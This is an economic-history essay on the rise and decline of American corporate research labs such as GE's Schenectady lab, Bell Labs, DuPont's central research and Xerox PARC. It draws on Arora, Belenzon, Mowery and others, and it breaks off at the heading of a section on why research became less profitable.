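# The rise and retreat of corporate research labs, and the comparison with today's AI labs

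## Why companies began to do their own research

A corporate research lab is a company unit that does scientific research at some distance from the divisions that make and sell products. In the United States, General Electric, AT&T, DuPont and Eastman Kodak led the way in building them in the early twentieth century. Arora and Belenzon (2023), in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*, put their heyday between the 1930s and the 1980s. Many leading companies have since closed their labs or turned them towards applications, though Arora and Belenzon note that corporate research still flourishes in artificial intelligence, funded by companies including Google, OpenAI and Meta. People who compare these companies with the old labs mostly want to know whether the research will last, since the firms could stop paying for it, and who besides the firms will benefit. Part of the answer lies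 in why companies took up science after seeing no need to for a long time.

Economists distinguish between basic research, applied research and development. Basic research is done to understand something without a particular use in mind. In 1901, for example, the physicist Owen Richardson showed that the current leaving a hot lamp filament consists of electrons escaping from its surface. Applied research is done to understand something for a particular use, such as finding out why light bulbs blacken in order to make them last longer. Development turns the knowledge into a product, such as a bulb that a factory can make cheaply.

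A company's research usually also benefits others who did not pay for it, including rivals. These benefits are called spillovers. Apple, for example, used ideas from Xerox's research centre, PARC. Appropriability is the degree to which a company can keep the returns from its own research. A firm that sells nine out of ten lamps can keep much of the return from developing a better one, because most lamp buyers are already its customers, and a patent helps it keep more. Absorptive capacity is the in-house knowledge a company needs to judge and use discoveries made elsewhere. For example, a firm without chemists may be unable to run a chemical process even if it owns the patent.

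### Buying inventions before 1900

Nineteenth-century American companies mostly got their inventions by buying patents from independent inventors. The railroads did not invent the steam engine and Western Union did not invent the telegraph, as Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2019) point out in a longer paper also called *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*.

An act of 1836 let inventors transfer all or part of a patent by written contract, and the Patent Office kept copies. *Patent Alchemy* (Lamoreaux, Sokoloff and Sutthiphisal, 2013) uses those copies to reconstruct the trade in patents. American sellers filed 133 such contracts in January 1851, and 71 percent covered only a limited area, sometimes a single county. In January 1911 they filed 1,869. Almost all of these gave the buyer rights to the whole country, and nearly two-thirds came before the Patent Office had issued the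 patent. Patent attorneys had become this market's brokers, because they saw promising inventions early and knew which manufacturers might want them. Inventors who could sell their patents had no need to found a company or join one. Among the most celebrated inventors of the late nineteenth century, employees accounted for only about a tenth of the patents and founders of businesses for less than a quarter.

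Large companies had laboratories in these years, but used them to test materials, check quality, fix production problems and examine inventions offered by outsiders. At the American Bell Telephone Company, from which AT&T grew, the patent department examined these inventions. Its head, T. D. Lockwood, said in 1885 that it "never will pay commercially, to keep an establishment of professional inventors". In the fuller version of the statement, quoted in Arora's slides *Back to the future*, Lockwood wanted the department to look first at inventions from the public and only then at those from the company's own employees.

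This view was sensible at the time, since Bell bought only a small fraction of the inventions it examined, and the inventors bore the cost of the failures. Companies that knew how to buy inventions had also not yet learned to manage inventors as employees. *Inventors, Firms, and the Market for Technology* (Lamoreaux and Sokoloff, 1999) describes employees who resisted signing over their patents and who left so often that the contracts were hard to enforce.

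### German dyes and American lamps

The first companies to do their own research were German. Mowery's *The Boundaries of the U.S. Firm in R&D* (1995) dates the first in-house labs in the German chemical industry to the 1870s. German firms such as Bayer and BASF held about half of the world's synthetic dye business by 1870 and about 85 percent by 1900, according to ICIS's *Germany beat the British to dominate dyes* (2008). Britain and the United States had more raw materials and larger home markets, so neither factor can explain the German lead. Cramer's *Patent Law, Research, and Competitiveness* reports the usual explanation, which is that patent law rewarded new processes, universities trained many chemists, and the leading firms put those chemists to work in labs. But German firms already had half the market before the labs existed, so the labs can at most explain how they went on to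 take most of the rest.

American managers could see from the dye makers that science might be profitable, but General Electric acted only when it faced a direct threat. Its lighting business depended on one design, the carbon-filament vacuum bulb that Thomas Edison had invented in 1879. By 1900 the company had nearly 90 percent of lamp sales, but the Edison patents had expired in 1894 and chemists in Europe were producing alternatives. Carl Auer von Welsbach's glowing mantle made gas lamps competitive again. Walther Nernst's electric lamp needed no vacuum and was 50 percent more efficient than GE's bulb. Westinghouse, GE's main rival, bought the American rights to Nernst's lamp, which showed that a company that relied on buying inventions could lose them to a competitor.

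GE's management therefore approved a research laboratory proposed by Charles Steinmetz, one of its engineers. The lab opened in Schenectady, New York, on December 15, 1900. EBSCO, a reference publisher, describes it as a defensive measure and as the first attempt by an American corporation to make science part of its competitive strategy. Steinmetz and the inventor Elihu Thomson both declined to run it, and the job went to Willis Whitney, a young chemist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to the Edison Tech Center's *General Electric Research Lab History*, the lab was first housed in Steinmetz's garage.

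Two results made the lab's reputation. In 1910 William Coolidge produced a tungsten filament that lasted longer than carbon ones. Irving Langmuir, who had a doctorate from Göttingen, then studied why the glass of the bulbs blackened, a problem GE had failed to fix by trial and error. He found that the black deposit was tungsten evaporating from the hot filament, so even a perfect vacuum would do little to extend the bulb's life. He filled the bulb with an inert gas that scattered the evaporating particles, and the gas-filled bulb of 1913 became the industry standard. The same research led to fundamental discoveries in surface chemistry, for which Langmuir won a Nobel Prize in 1932. Basic science in these labs typically began this way, with an attempt to fix a product.

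Westinghouse faced the same scientific advances as GE but did much less research. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2022) attributes this partly to scale, since Westinghouse sold far fewer lamps over which to spread the cost of research. In addition, the 1911 settlement of a government antitrust case led GE to license its lamp patents to Westinghouse and the two firms to share technical information, so Westinghouse could get much of the benefit of GE's lab without paying for its own. Foreign competition was therefore not enough to make a company do research unless the company also had a large enough share of the market to make the results worthwhile.

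### What a patent did not include

In the 1910s DuPont, then chiefly a maker of explosives, tried to start producing viscose rayon, an artificial silk, under British patents. It failed repeatedly. The company had the legal right to use the process, but nobody there understood it well enough to make it work. DuPont began producing rayon only through a joint venture with a European manufacturer that already had the know-how. Arora and colleagues take this as a sign that technology was becoming too complex to buy in the old way.

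AT&T, Lockwood's old company, was still buying inventions, but it now needed physicists to make use of them. In 1907 Theodore Vail returned as president and committed the company to a telephone line from New York to San Francisco. Over that distance the signal would fade to nothing without an amplifier. According to Hoddeson's *The roots of solid-state research at Bell Labs*, the company hired the physicist Harold Arnold in January 1911 to work on the problem, and set up its first research branch three months later. In 1912 the independent inventor Lee De Forest offered AT&T the triode, a vacuum tube that could amplify weak signals. At the currents a telephone line needed, the tube filled with a blue haze and stopped transmitting, and De Forest did not understand why. The purchase succeeded because Arnold and a team of some 25 researchers spent two years turning the triode into a reliable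 high-vacuum device. The line opened in January 1915.

Some companies instead hired contract research firms, such as Arthur D. Little and the Mellon Institute, which operated throughout the period. Mowery found that these firms mostly did simple jobs, such as analysing materials. For more open-ended work, a client could not write a contract that covered every outcome, and once one side had put money into a project, the other could demand better terms. The client also needed its own experts to pose the question and use the answer. Independent labs' share of the scientific staff in American industrial research fell from 15 percent in 1921 to 7 percent in 1946.

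Lamoreaux and Sokoloff think historians have made too much of such difficulties, because the patent market had worked well. They give more weight to the rising cost and risk of inventing, which had become hard for individuals to bear and made a salary more attractive. The two explanations are compatible, but the rayon and triode cases are hard to explain by cost alone. In both, the trouble began after the inventors had finished their work and sold it.

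### Weak universities

American universities had little science to offer companies in the fields that mattered most, although companies could in principle have used it for free. The physics behind the vacuum tube came largely from Britain and Germany. Until the 1930s, no leading American university awarded more than two doctorates a year in electrical engineering. The University of Chicago, one of the two American universities that spent the most on research, spent about $2.6 million in 1929–30, while DuPont budgeted $5.5 million for research in 1930 and AT&T budgeted $23.2 million.

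These figures come from the 2022 paper by Arora and colleagues, which also tests the explanation statistically, using data on 466 companies that took out patents between 1926 and 1940. The economists measured a company's investment in science by its published papers, lab staff and prominent scientists. They measured how much its technology depended on science by whether its patents cited scientific articles, and American weakness in each field by the share of papers that came from Europe. Companies whose patents cited science had about 350 lab staff on average, compared with 23 for the rest. Those that invested in science tended to rely on fields where the United States trailed, and they tended to be large, with big market shares in industries that had few competitors. The economists describe these results as associations. The data can't rule out the possibility that rich companies filed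 more scientific patents and ran bigger labs because they were rich.

Mowery sees universities as more helpful to industry. State universities in particular shaped their courses and research around local industry, and they trained people whom the labs hired. Of the 176 doctoral students the chemist Carl Marvel supervised at the University of Illinois, 46 went to DuPont. The two views differ less than they seem to, because a university can teach chemistry well without leading the world in it. But the difference matters for explaining the labs' later decline. If companies did science because universities could not, then the growth of university research after the Second World War removed one of their reasons, which the 2022 paper suggests as a possible cause of the decline.

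### Antitrust law

The last cause was antitrust law. By the late 1890s the courts had interpreted the Sherman Antitrust Act as forbidding agreements to fix prices or divide markets. Companies merged with their competitors instead, until the Supreme Court's *Northern Securities* decision of 1904 made that risky too. A dominant firm that wanted to grow now had reason to look for new products. George Eastman, facing the threat of antitrust suits, saw research as a way for Kodak to diversify. DuPont used research to move beyond gunpowder even before a 1913 decision forced the company to give up part of its explosives business.

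Mowery, who sets out this argument most fully, is careful to limit it. Britain tolerated cartels and its companies did less research than American ones, which is consistent with the argument, but Germany also tolerated cartels and its companies did a great deal of research. The timing is also a problem, because GE opened its laboratory four years before *Northern Securities*. And for decades the law did not stop companies from buying technology. DuPont obtained many of its major products and processes from outside before 1940.

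Antitrust is a more plausible explanation for why the labs later grew so large, because it made it hard for dominant companies to grow through acquisitions. Thurman Arnold took over the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in 1938 and brought 312 cases by 1942, compared with 46 from 1932 to 1937. DuPont's senior managers concluded that they could no longer acquire companies or technologies in related industries, so they looked to their own scientists for new products, encouraged by the recent success of nylon. But antitrust law often left dominant companies with their market power, and the labs depended on that too. GE's 1911 settlement left its system of patent licences largely intact, and with it an effective cartel in electric lamps, so the company could expect to keep most of what its research earned.

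### The scale by mid-century

American manufacturers had perhaps a hundred research labs in 1900 and more than 2,300 by 1946. The 1900 figure may be too high, because it relies on founding dates that companies reported decades later and probably includes rooms where staff only tested materials. The number of scientists and engineers working in the labs is better documented, because it comes from surveys taken at the time.

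| Year | All manufacturing | Chemicals | Electrical machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 2,775 | 1,102 | 199 |
| 1927 | 6,320 | 1,812 | 732 |
| 1933 | 10,927 | 3,255 | 1,322 |
| 1940 | 27,777 | 7,675 | 3,269 |
| 1946 | 45,941 | 14,066 | 6,993 |

According to Mowery's figures, employment in research labs rose by more than 70 percent between 1927 and 1933, through the worst of the Depression. Wartime government contracts account for some of the increase after 1940. Much of the work was development. In interwar data from Arora and colleagues, DuPont had more than 3,000 lab personnel but published only 21 scientific papers between 1926 and 1940. Research was also concentrated, with the ten largest labs employing half of all lab personnel in their sample.

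Industry paid for about two-thirds of American research and development in the 1930s. By 1953 its share had fallen to 44 percent because federal spending, much of it military, had grown even faster than industry's. A large part of the government's money went to labs outside government. In the 1950s, AT&T, DuPont, IBM, Kodak and similar companies employed tens of thousands of scientists.

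## How Bell Labs, DuPont and Xerox PARC worked and how they ended

AT&T, DuPont and Xerox all paid for science with money from businesses that rivals found hard to compete with: the telephone network, chemicals and the plain-paper copier. They differed in what they could do with a useful result. AT&T could make a new device in its own factories and install it in its own network, and DuPont could build a plant to make a new product. Xerox knew how to sell copiers, but much of what its researchers invented had little to do with copying.

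### Bell Labs and the telephone monopoly

AT&T set up Bell Telephone Laboratories as a separate company on January 1, 1925. AT&T and its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, each owned half and paid for the work. AT&T was vertically integrated, meaning that it owned successive stages of its business. Bell Labs designed equipment, Western Electric made it, and AT&T's operating companies bought it. According to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017), the operating companies controlled 98 percent of American long-distance facilities and 85 percent of local ones in 1956.

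Telephone customers ultimately paid for Bell Labs. AT&T was a regulated monopoly and could include the cost of research in the price of every call, which MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs* calls a "research tax". In 1982 the local operating companies alone paid $464.5 million for basic research and systems engineering. Gertner (2026) reports in *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* that Bell Labs employed about 25,000 people in the early 1980s on a budget of $2 billion a year. Most of them worked in development. When the staff numbered about 24,000, only about 1,300 worked in research.

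The network also gave the researchers a steady supply of problems. Engineers had to get a call from New York to London, then make it clearer and cheaper, then carry a million calls a day and bill for them. They also had to find a cable sheathing that marine worms could not chew through. Gertner, who wrote a history of the Labs, thinks the link to the factory and the network mattered most, because researchers knew that a good idea would be used. In March 1955 Morris Tanenbaum made a transistor from silicon, which was more plentiful than germanium and withstood heat better. That night he wrote in his notebook, "It should be a cinch to make," already thinking about manufacturing.

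Accounts differ on how much freedom Bell Labs researchers had. Hackaday's *What Would It Take To Recreate Bell Labs?* (2024) describes people who could spend years on whatever interested them. Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great* describes tighter limits in the early decades. In 1932 Karl Jansky, whose job was to find the sources of static on transatlantic radio calls, discovered that some of it came from interstellar space. The discovery founded radio astronomy, but management barred him from pursuing it. In 1938 Mervin Kelly, the director of research, let a small group choose its own problems, but only within the study of semiconductors. Researchers had more freedom after the war. In *The bell tolls for Bell Labs* (Physics Today, 2008), the physicist Dick Slusher says that for 30 of his 41 years there the criterion was "Do good physics".

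### Davisson's accident

Bell Labs' first Nobel Prize came from work that nobody could have planned. Brian Potter's *How Bell Labs Won Its First Nobel Prize* (2025), published in his newsletter Construction Physics, traces it to a patent dispute. AT&T and General Electric both claimed the high-vacuum tube, and the dispute raised questions about how electrons leave a metal surface. Clinton Davisson, a physicist at Western Electric, began studying these questions before Bell Labs existed. He noticed that a few of the electrons striking a metal target bounced back with almost all their energy, and he wanted to use them to probe the structure of atoms. Management did not give scientists a general right to follow their curiosity, so Davisson had to argue for the time.

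In 1925 a bottle of liquid air exploded in the laboratory. Air rushed into Davisson's vacuum tube and oxidised the hot nickel target. Davisson and an assistant, Lester Germer, baked the target for a long time to clean it, and the heat turned its many tiny crystals into a few large ones. When they resumed the experiment, the electrons, which had scattered smoothly before, came off strongly at certain angles and weakly at others.

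Davisson learned of a possible explanation on a trip to England in 1926, where the physicist Max Born cited his older measurements as possible evidence for Louis de Broglie's theory that every particle behaves as a wave, with a wavelength equal to Planck's constant divided by the particle's momentum. Davisson and Germer tested the theory with a single nickel crystal. Electrons accelerated through 54 volts came off the crystal most strongly at an angle of 50 degrees. Waves reflected from neighbouring rows of atoms reinforce each other when the spacing of the rows, multiplied by the sine of the angle, equals one wavelength. The rows were 0.215 nanometres apart, which gave a wavelength of 0.165 nanometres, close to the 0.167 predicted by de Broglie's formula.

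The two published the result in 1927, and Davisson shared the 1937 Nobel Prize with G. P. Thomson, who had found the same effect independently in Britain. AT&T got no product from the work, but it helped the company recruit. The physicist William Shockley found Bell Labs attractive partly because of Davisson's work. The story is a good argument for letting researchers follow up surprises, but it is weaker evidence that doing so is worthwhile, because historians seldom write about projects that changed direction and found nothing.

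### The transistor

Shockley arrived in the middle of the Depression, when universities paid physicists with doctorates $1,500 to $1,800 a year and Kelly had money to hire them. Kelly wanted to replace the electromechanical relays that connected calls in telephone exchanges. The relays were expensive to maintain, and he hoped that semiconductors could do the switching with no moving parts. Semiconductors are materials such as silicon and germanium that conduct electricity better than an insulator and worse than a metal. Bell engineers already used them in some devices, but relied on rules of thumb. For one device, they bought copper only from a particular mine because it worked best, though nobody knew why.

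Much of the missing knowledge came from research during the Second World War. Radar needed semiconductor crystals, and a group at Purdue University learned to prepare pure germanium. At Bell Labs, Russell Ohl and two metallurgists made increasingly pure silicon. Further work showed that adding tiny amounts of chosen elements gave the material predictable electrical properties. In 1945 Kelly reorganised the physicists into small mixed teams. Shockley's team included theorists, experimenters, a chemist and a circuit expert.

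Shockley tried to control the current through a sliver of semiconductor by applying a voltage to a metal plate beside it, but the design failed. John Bardeen, a theorist on the team, worked out that charges were collecting at the surface and never reaching the interior. Bardeen and Walter Brattain studied the surface and, in December 1947, built the first transistor, an amplifier that used this effect. Unlike Davisson's discovery, the transistor met a need that management had identified ten years earlier, although the route to it was just as hard to foresee.

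### The 1956 decree

In January 1949 the federal government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T, charging that AT&T had shut competitors out of the telephone equipment market. While the case was pending, AT&T shared its transistor technology widely. In April 1952 it taught the technology to more than 100 people from almost 40 companies at a nine-day symposium, and over 30 companies then each paid a $25,000 advance for a licence. Sony took a licence the next year and used transistors in its pocket radios.

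Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, compared how often later patents cited the transistor patents with how often they cited similar patents from other companies. Citations to the transistor patents jumped after 1952. A later cut in royalties brought no further increase, which suggests that access and teaching mattered more than price. DuPont had found much the same with viscose rayon, when it could not learn the process from the patents it owned.

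The Defense Department relied on Bell Labs and lobbied to keep AT&T whole. The settlement of January 1956, known as the consent decree, therefore let AT&T keep Western Electric. It required AT&T to license its existing patents without royalties and to stay out of any business other than telecommunications. The licensing requirement covered 7,820 patents, 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force. More than half had their main use outside telecommunications.

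To measure how other inventors used Bell's patents, Watzinger and colleagues matched 4,533 of them with about 70,000 patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of earlier citations. The two groups were cited at the same rate until 1954. In 1955, when companies could already expect the decree, other companies began citing the Bell patents more often than the matched patents. Over about five years, the increase was 17 percent, or around 1,000 extra citations. Young, small companies and individual inventors increased their citations of Bell patents by 32 percent, and larger, older companies by about 6 percent.

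None of the increase came in telecommunications equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. Competitors could now make telephones under AT&T's patents, but AT&T's operating companies still bought from Western Electric. The final version of the study, published in 2020, also reports a lasting increase in innovation only in other industries.

Citations are an imperfect measure of invention, partly because patent examiners add some of them. The estimate also assumes that, without the decree, the Bell patents would have continued to track the others. Shockley and other Bell scientists left in these years to join or start companies, which could have explained the increase, but the economists found that it came from inventors with no connection to Bell. Much of the spillover from Bell Labs therefore happened because the government required it. AT&T's own follow-on patenting fell by less than other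 companies' rose, probably because regulation still guaranteed its income. Its research shifted towards telecommunications.

### The end of the monopoly

AT&T's monopoly paid for research at Bell Labs but also slowed its use. Butler (2010), in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, notes that AT&T could delay introducing its inventions to protect its returns, and often did. Bell Labs conceived the cellular telephone network in the late 1940s but began testing one in Chicago only in the late 1970s, though regulators caused part of that delay.

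The government sued again in 1974. AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up its local operating companies and did so in 1984, which ended their payments to Bell Labs. In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business as Lucent Technologies, which took most of Bell Labs with it. Lucent had to compete for equipment sales and could not pass the cost of physics research on to telephone customers. It merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. By 2008 only a few scientists were still doing basic physics at Bell Labs, and former colleagues told Physics Today that the field was dead there. The Finnish company Nokia now owns what remains of the labs.

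In *What Would It Take to Recreate Bell Labs?* (2024), Potter doubts that anyone could build such a lab now. According to the summary in The Browser's *Recreating Feet*, his main reason is that the lab depended on wartime discoveries and a vertically integrated monopoly, conditions that no longer exist. Bell Labs may also have helped weaken the monopoly that funded it. Hackaday, also drawing on Potter, says AT&T might have faced stiff competition by the 1990s even without a court order, because transistors and the technologies that followed let many more companies into the business.

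The history of the transistor supports Potter's point about the war. John Pierce, a Bell engineer, said that without the wartime work on materials "you wouldn't have stood a ghost of a chance" of making one. But Kelly had hired Shockley and set up the semiconductor group before the war. A monopoly wasn't enough by itself either. Telephone monopolies were common abroad, and Gertner observes that other telecommunications companies did no comparable research. AT&T's managers chose to spend money on research, and Potter's two conditions explain why they could afford to.

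### DuPont and nylon

DuPont had no regulator to guarantee its income and paid for research from the profits of its chemical businesses. The executives who ran those businesses could reasonably ask what they were getting in return. Charles Stine, who became head of research in 1924, persuaded them to support a group with no specific product to develop. SCI's *Changing face of innovation in the US chemical industry* (2016) sums up his model as hiring smart chemists, equipping them well and trusting them to invent materials that sold. The group began in 1927, and other DuPont chemists called its building "Purity Hall". Stine persuaded Wallace Carothers to leave Harvard and lead its work in organic chemistry.

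Chemists disagreed about whether rubber, silk and cellulose consisted of very long molecules, now called polymers, or clusters of small ones. Carothers proposed to settle the argument by building long molecules using reactions that chemists already understood. For example, an acid and an alcohol join to form an ester and release water. If each molecule has a reactive group at both ends, the molecules can keep joining to form a chain.

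At first the chains stopped growing too early because the water released by the reaction broke the links again. In 1930 Julian Hill, a chemist in the group, removed the water with a special still and got much longer chains. He found that the molten material could be drawn into threads, and that stretching a cooled thread made it strong by lining up its molecules. The discovery settled the scientific argument, but these polyesters melted at too low a temperature for DuPont to use them as a clothing fibre.

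Stine's freedom had given DuPont the science, but it took pressure from his successor, Elmer Bolton, to turn it into a fibre. Carothers returned to the problem in 1934 and replaced the alcohols with amines, which form links that hold the chains together more firmly. His group made the polymer now called nylon 6,6 in February 1935. Bolton chose it over a rival candidate partly because DuPont could make both of its ingredients from benzene, a cheap product of coal. Engineers then had to learn to make the ingredients in bulk and to spin the molten polymer, and DuPont's earlier experience in making fibres helped. Nylon stockings went on sale across the United States in May 1940.

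### The search for new nylons

After the war DuPont greatly expanded its fundamental research in the hope of finding "new nylons". It found valuable materials, including Kevlar, the fibre used in bulletproof vests, but none repeated nylon's success. Nylon had replaced silk, which was expensive and already in demand, whereas later materials often had to compete with good synthetics, including DuPont's own. Corfam, an artificial leather for shoes, lost the company about $100 million before DuPont dropped it in 1971.

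Arora and colleagues point out that in the 1960s DuPont's central research unit published more articles in the leading American chemistry journal than MIT and Caltech combined. Charles Pedersen, a DuPont chemist, discovered crown ethers, ring-shaped molecules that can selectively bind other particles, and shared the Nobel Prize in 1987. In his Nobel lecture, quoted in Scientific American's *DuPont Cutbacks Send a Chill through Delaware's Science Community*, he thanked DuPont for its encouragement even when the work seemed unlikely to have much practical impact. Pedersen thought another company might not have allowed it.

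DuPont ended this research without a court order. In 2015 the activist investor Trian campaigned to break up the company and narrowly lost a shareholder vote. That December DuPont announced a merger with Dow and cost cuts. It also announced in a memo that Central Research & Development would be "substantially redesigned" as a unit called Science & Innovation from January 2016 (quoted from a trade magazine by the chemistry blog Chemjobber, 2015). Employees told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Death of DuPont*, 2016) that more than half of the 270 researchers had lost their jobs and that fewer than a fifth would stay in the new unit. DuPont called such accounts speculation and declined to give its own figures.

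### Xerox PARC

Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center, or PARC, in 1970. The company's patents had given it a near-monopoly on plain-paper copying, and its managers worried that offices might one day use less paper. They put the lab in California, across the country from the divisions that designed and sold copiers. Robert Taylor, who had funded computer research for the Defense Department, recruited many of its computer scientists. They were largely free to choose their projects but were expected to build systems they could use every day themselves.

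In 1973 PARC researchers completed the Alto, a computer for one person, with a mouse and a screen that could show any image as a pattern of dots. Robert Metcalfe and David Boggs designed Ethernet to connect Altos. The computers shared a single cable, and each waited until the cable was idle before sending. If two sent at once, both stopped and waited a random time before trying again. Gary Starkweather's laser printer worked like a copier, except that a laser drew the page directly on the light-sensitive drum. Starkweather had started on it at Xerox's laboratory in Webster, New York, where managers opposed the idea, and moved to PARC in 1971 to continue.

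Xerox made billions of dollars from laser printing, far more than PARC had cost, contrary to the common story that it invented modern computing and gained nothing from it. It introduced a commercial laser printer, the 9700, in 1977. Xerox's existing business was important to this success because the printer used the same drum, toner and paper handling as a copier, and the sales force could offer it to customers who already leased Xerox machines.

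For the computer, the story is closer to the truth. Xerox never sold the Alto as an ordinary product. Its successor, the Star, reached the market in 1981 at about $16,600 per workstation, and an office needed several, along with a printer and a machine to store files. IBM's first personal computer went on sale the same year, starting at $1,565. Apple did let Xerox buy 100,000 of its shares for about $1 million before it went public. In return, Xerox showed Apple's engineers PARC's software, and Apple later put many of the ideas into the Macintosh.

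Other people started companies using PARC's technology. Metcalfe co-founded 3Com, which sold Ethernet equipment, and John Warnock and Charles Geschke founded Adobe around a language for describing printed pages. In *Graceful Exits and Missed Opportunities* (2002), Henry Chesbrough studied 35 companies that grew out of Xerox's research. Those that went public were eventually worth about twice as much together as Xerox. The ratio somewhat exaggerates what Xerox gave up, because Xerox's share price had collapsed by then and a few very successful companies, including Adobe, accounted for much of the total.

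This value also shouldn't be counted as money Xerox could have collected by keeping the inventions. 3Com prospered by connecting IBM's personal computers, which Xerox did not make. Adobe's founders first meant to sell complete printing systems, but succeeded after licensing the software to printer makers such as Apple. Chesbrough attributes the companies' success to finding ways of making money that differed from Xerox's. Xerox judged projects by whether they fitted its own business, and many that failed this test became valuable only after their founders changed the product and found other customers.

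PARC outlasted the copier monopoly by decades. In 1975 Xerox settled a federal antitrust case by agreeing to license its copier patents, and Japanese manufacturers later took much of the market. In 2002, during a financial crisis, Xerox made PARC a separate subsidiary that sought research contracts from other companies and the government. In April 2023 it donated PARC to SRI International, a non-profit research institute.

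## How far companies withdrew from science, and why

Bell Labs, DuPont's central lab and Xerox PARC each declined in different circumstances, so their histories can't show whether American companies in general withdrew from science. Economists have studied that question using official surveys of research spending and the papers that company scientists publish. Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and their co-authors have done most of this work.

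### Spending on research

The National Science Foundation surveys companies about how their R&D is divided between research and development. In its figures, which Arora and colleagues use in their 2019 paper, basic and applied research together fell from about 30 percent of business R&D in 1985 to under 20 percent in 2015. The share fell because research spending grew more slowly than total R&D, which grew steadily. Research spending rose during the 1980s but barely grew from 1990 to 2010.

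The decline in research's share of corporate R&D seems to have stopped around 2008. *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) uses NSF figures that run to 2018. In those figures, research made up about 20 percent of the R&D that companies both funded and performed in 2008, and the share stayed near that level afterwards. In 2017 businesses funded about $85 billion of basic and applied research, 43 percent of all the research in the United States. Most of the spending on large AI models came after these figures end.

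The R&D 100 awards, which a trade magazine gives each year to notable new technologies, show a much steeper fall. Fortune 500 companies won 41 percent of the awards in 1971 and 6 percent in 2006. But the awards recognise inventions rather than scientific discoveries, so the fall mainly shows that smaller organisations had become more important as inventors. Large companies' share of R&D spending fell less. Excluding federally funded R&D, companies with more than 10,000 employees accounted for 73 percent of spending in 1985 and 51 percent in 2008.

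### Counting papers

In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018) followed individual companies, because national totals don't separate companies that cut their research from new companies that never did any. Their sample was more than 4,000 listed American companies that spent money on R&D and had at least one patent between 1980 and 2006. They searched a database of scientific journals for papers with an author at one of these companies and found about 450,000.

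Among companies that published at all, the number of papers per company fell by nearly 40 percent a decade. Roughly half of that fall came from newcomers that published little. When the economists compared each company only with its own past, the fall was about 20 percent a decade. At that rate, a company that published 100 papers in 1980 would publish 80 in 1990, 64 in 2000 and about 56 in 2006, a total fall of about 44 percent. The paper gives 52 percent because it adds the declines together instead of compounding them.

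The fall was steeper in the most influential journals, at 32 percent a decade, which would reduce 100 papers to about 37 over the same period. There was no clear change in the least influential quarter of journals.

The 2019 paper also gives yearly averages for individual companies, and these show how uneven the retreat was:

| Company | Papers, 1980s | Papers, 1990s | Papers, 2000s | Patents, 1980s | Patents, 1990s | Patents, 2000s |
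|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 1,889 | 1,028 | 279 | 372 | 422 | 288 |
| IBM | 1,612 | 1,929 | 1,754 | 538 | 1,495 | 3,522 |
| GE | 603 | 471 | 762 | 908 | 876 | 1,269 |
| DuPont | 600 | 762 | 423 | 350 | 506 | 475 |

AT&T published fewer papers partly because Lucent took most of Bell Labs in 1996, but the number of papers Lucent published then halved. GE published more papers in the 2000s than in the 1980s, although its R&D budget grew even faster.

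Drug companies were the main exception. Pfizer, for example, published about 1,600 papers a year in the 2000s and about 2,000 a year in the early 2010s. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because patents protect drugs better than most products, and because companies need published evidence to persuade regulators and doctors. They also point to federal money for biomedical research, which grew from $2.5 billion in 1980 to $29 billion in 2015 and gave companies more science to build on. Even so, drug companies published less in the leading journals.

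### IBM's change of course

IBM turned away from science without closing its labs. In 1989 it changed the points system it used to reward its scientists, requiring them to earn 25 to 50 percent of their points from patents. In the mid-1990s its chief executive, Louis Gerstner, redirected research towards commercial applications. Investors may have had some influence even before Gerstner. Ralph Gomory, a former research director, said that IBM had played down the scanning tunnelling microscope, which won two of its scientists the 1986 Nobel Prize in physics, to investors for fear that the share price would drop.

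It is unclear how far IBM's science declined. In the 2018 paper, IBM's publications rise to 1,212 in 1992 and fall to 602 by 2006. The company averages in the 2019 paper are much higher and fall by only 9 percent between the 1990s and the 2000s. IBM kept most of its scientists, with 1,300 doctorate holders in its research labs in 1979 and 1,200 in 1998, while GE's central lab went from 1,649 to 475 over the same years. Both papers show that IBM's patents multiplied, so the clearest change is in what the company wanted from its scientists.

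### Less research or more secrecy?

If IBM's scientists were writing patents instead of papers, the company could have been doing as much research as before but publishing less of it. The same could be true of other companies. Arora and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that secrecy explains most of the decline.

The decline was in the leading journals, which the economists take to publish mostly basic research. A secretive company would mainly hold back applied results, since rivals can use those soonest, so the decline suggests that secrecy wasn't the main cause. This evidence is indirect because a journal's influence is only a rough guide to how basic its papers are.

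Acquisitions provide a better test, because a company that still valued science but had stopped publishing would pay for another company's scientific ability. The economists examined 26,884 acquisitions, comparing the price with the target's assets, sales, patents and papers. In the earlier half of the period, a target with 10 percent more papers sold for almost 2 percent more. In the later half, papers added nothing to the price, while patents were worth as much as before. Only 836 of the targets had published anything, so the result depends on a small part of the sample.

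The third reason is that the NSF's spending figures, which companies can report without revealing their results, also show a shift from research to development. Companies decide what to report as research, and some may have changed their labels. But it is unlikely that new labels, new publishing habits and lower acquisition prices would all suggest a retreat from science if there had been none. Some research probably did become secret, but most of the evidence suggests that companies put less of their effort into science.

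Share prices suggest that companies withdrew from research partly because they were getting less benefit from it. Among companies with long-established research, the market value associated with one scientific paper fell from about $900,000 in the 1980s to $295,000 by the end of the 1990s. These figures are statistical associations, not prices that anyone paid. If companies had cut research because it had become more expensive, the value of the scientific knowledge they already had should have risen, because it would have cost more to replace.

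Science had not become less useful for invention, but companies had less reason to do the research themselves. The share of American patents that cited scientific papers rose from about 10.6 percent in 1998 to 12 percent in 2008. The papers cited by companies' patents were about ten years old on average throughout the period, so inventors had not fallen back on older science.

### Why research became less profitable

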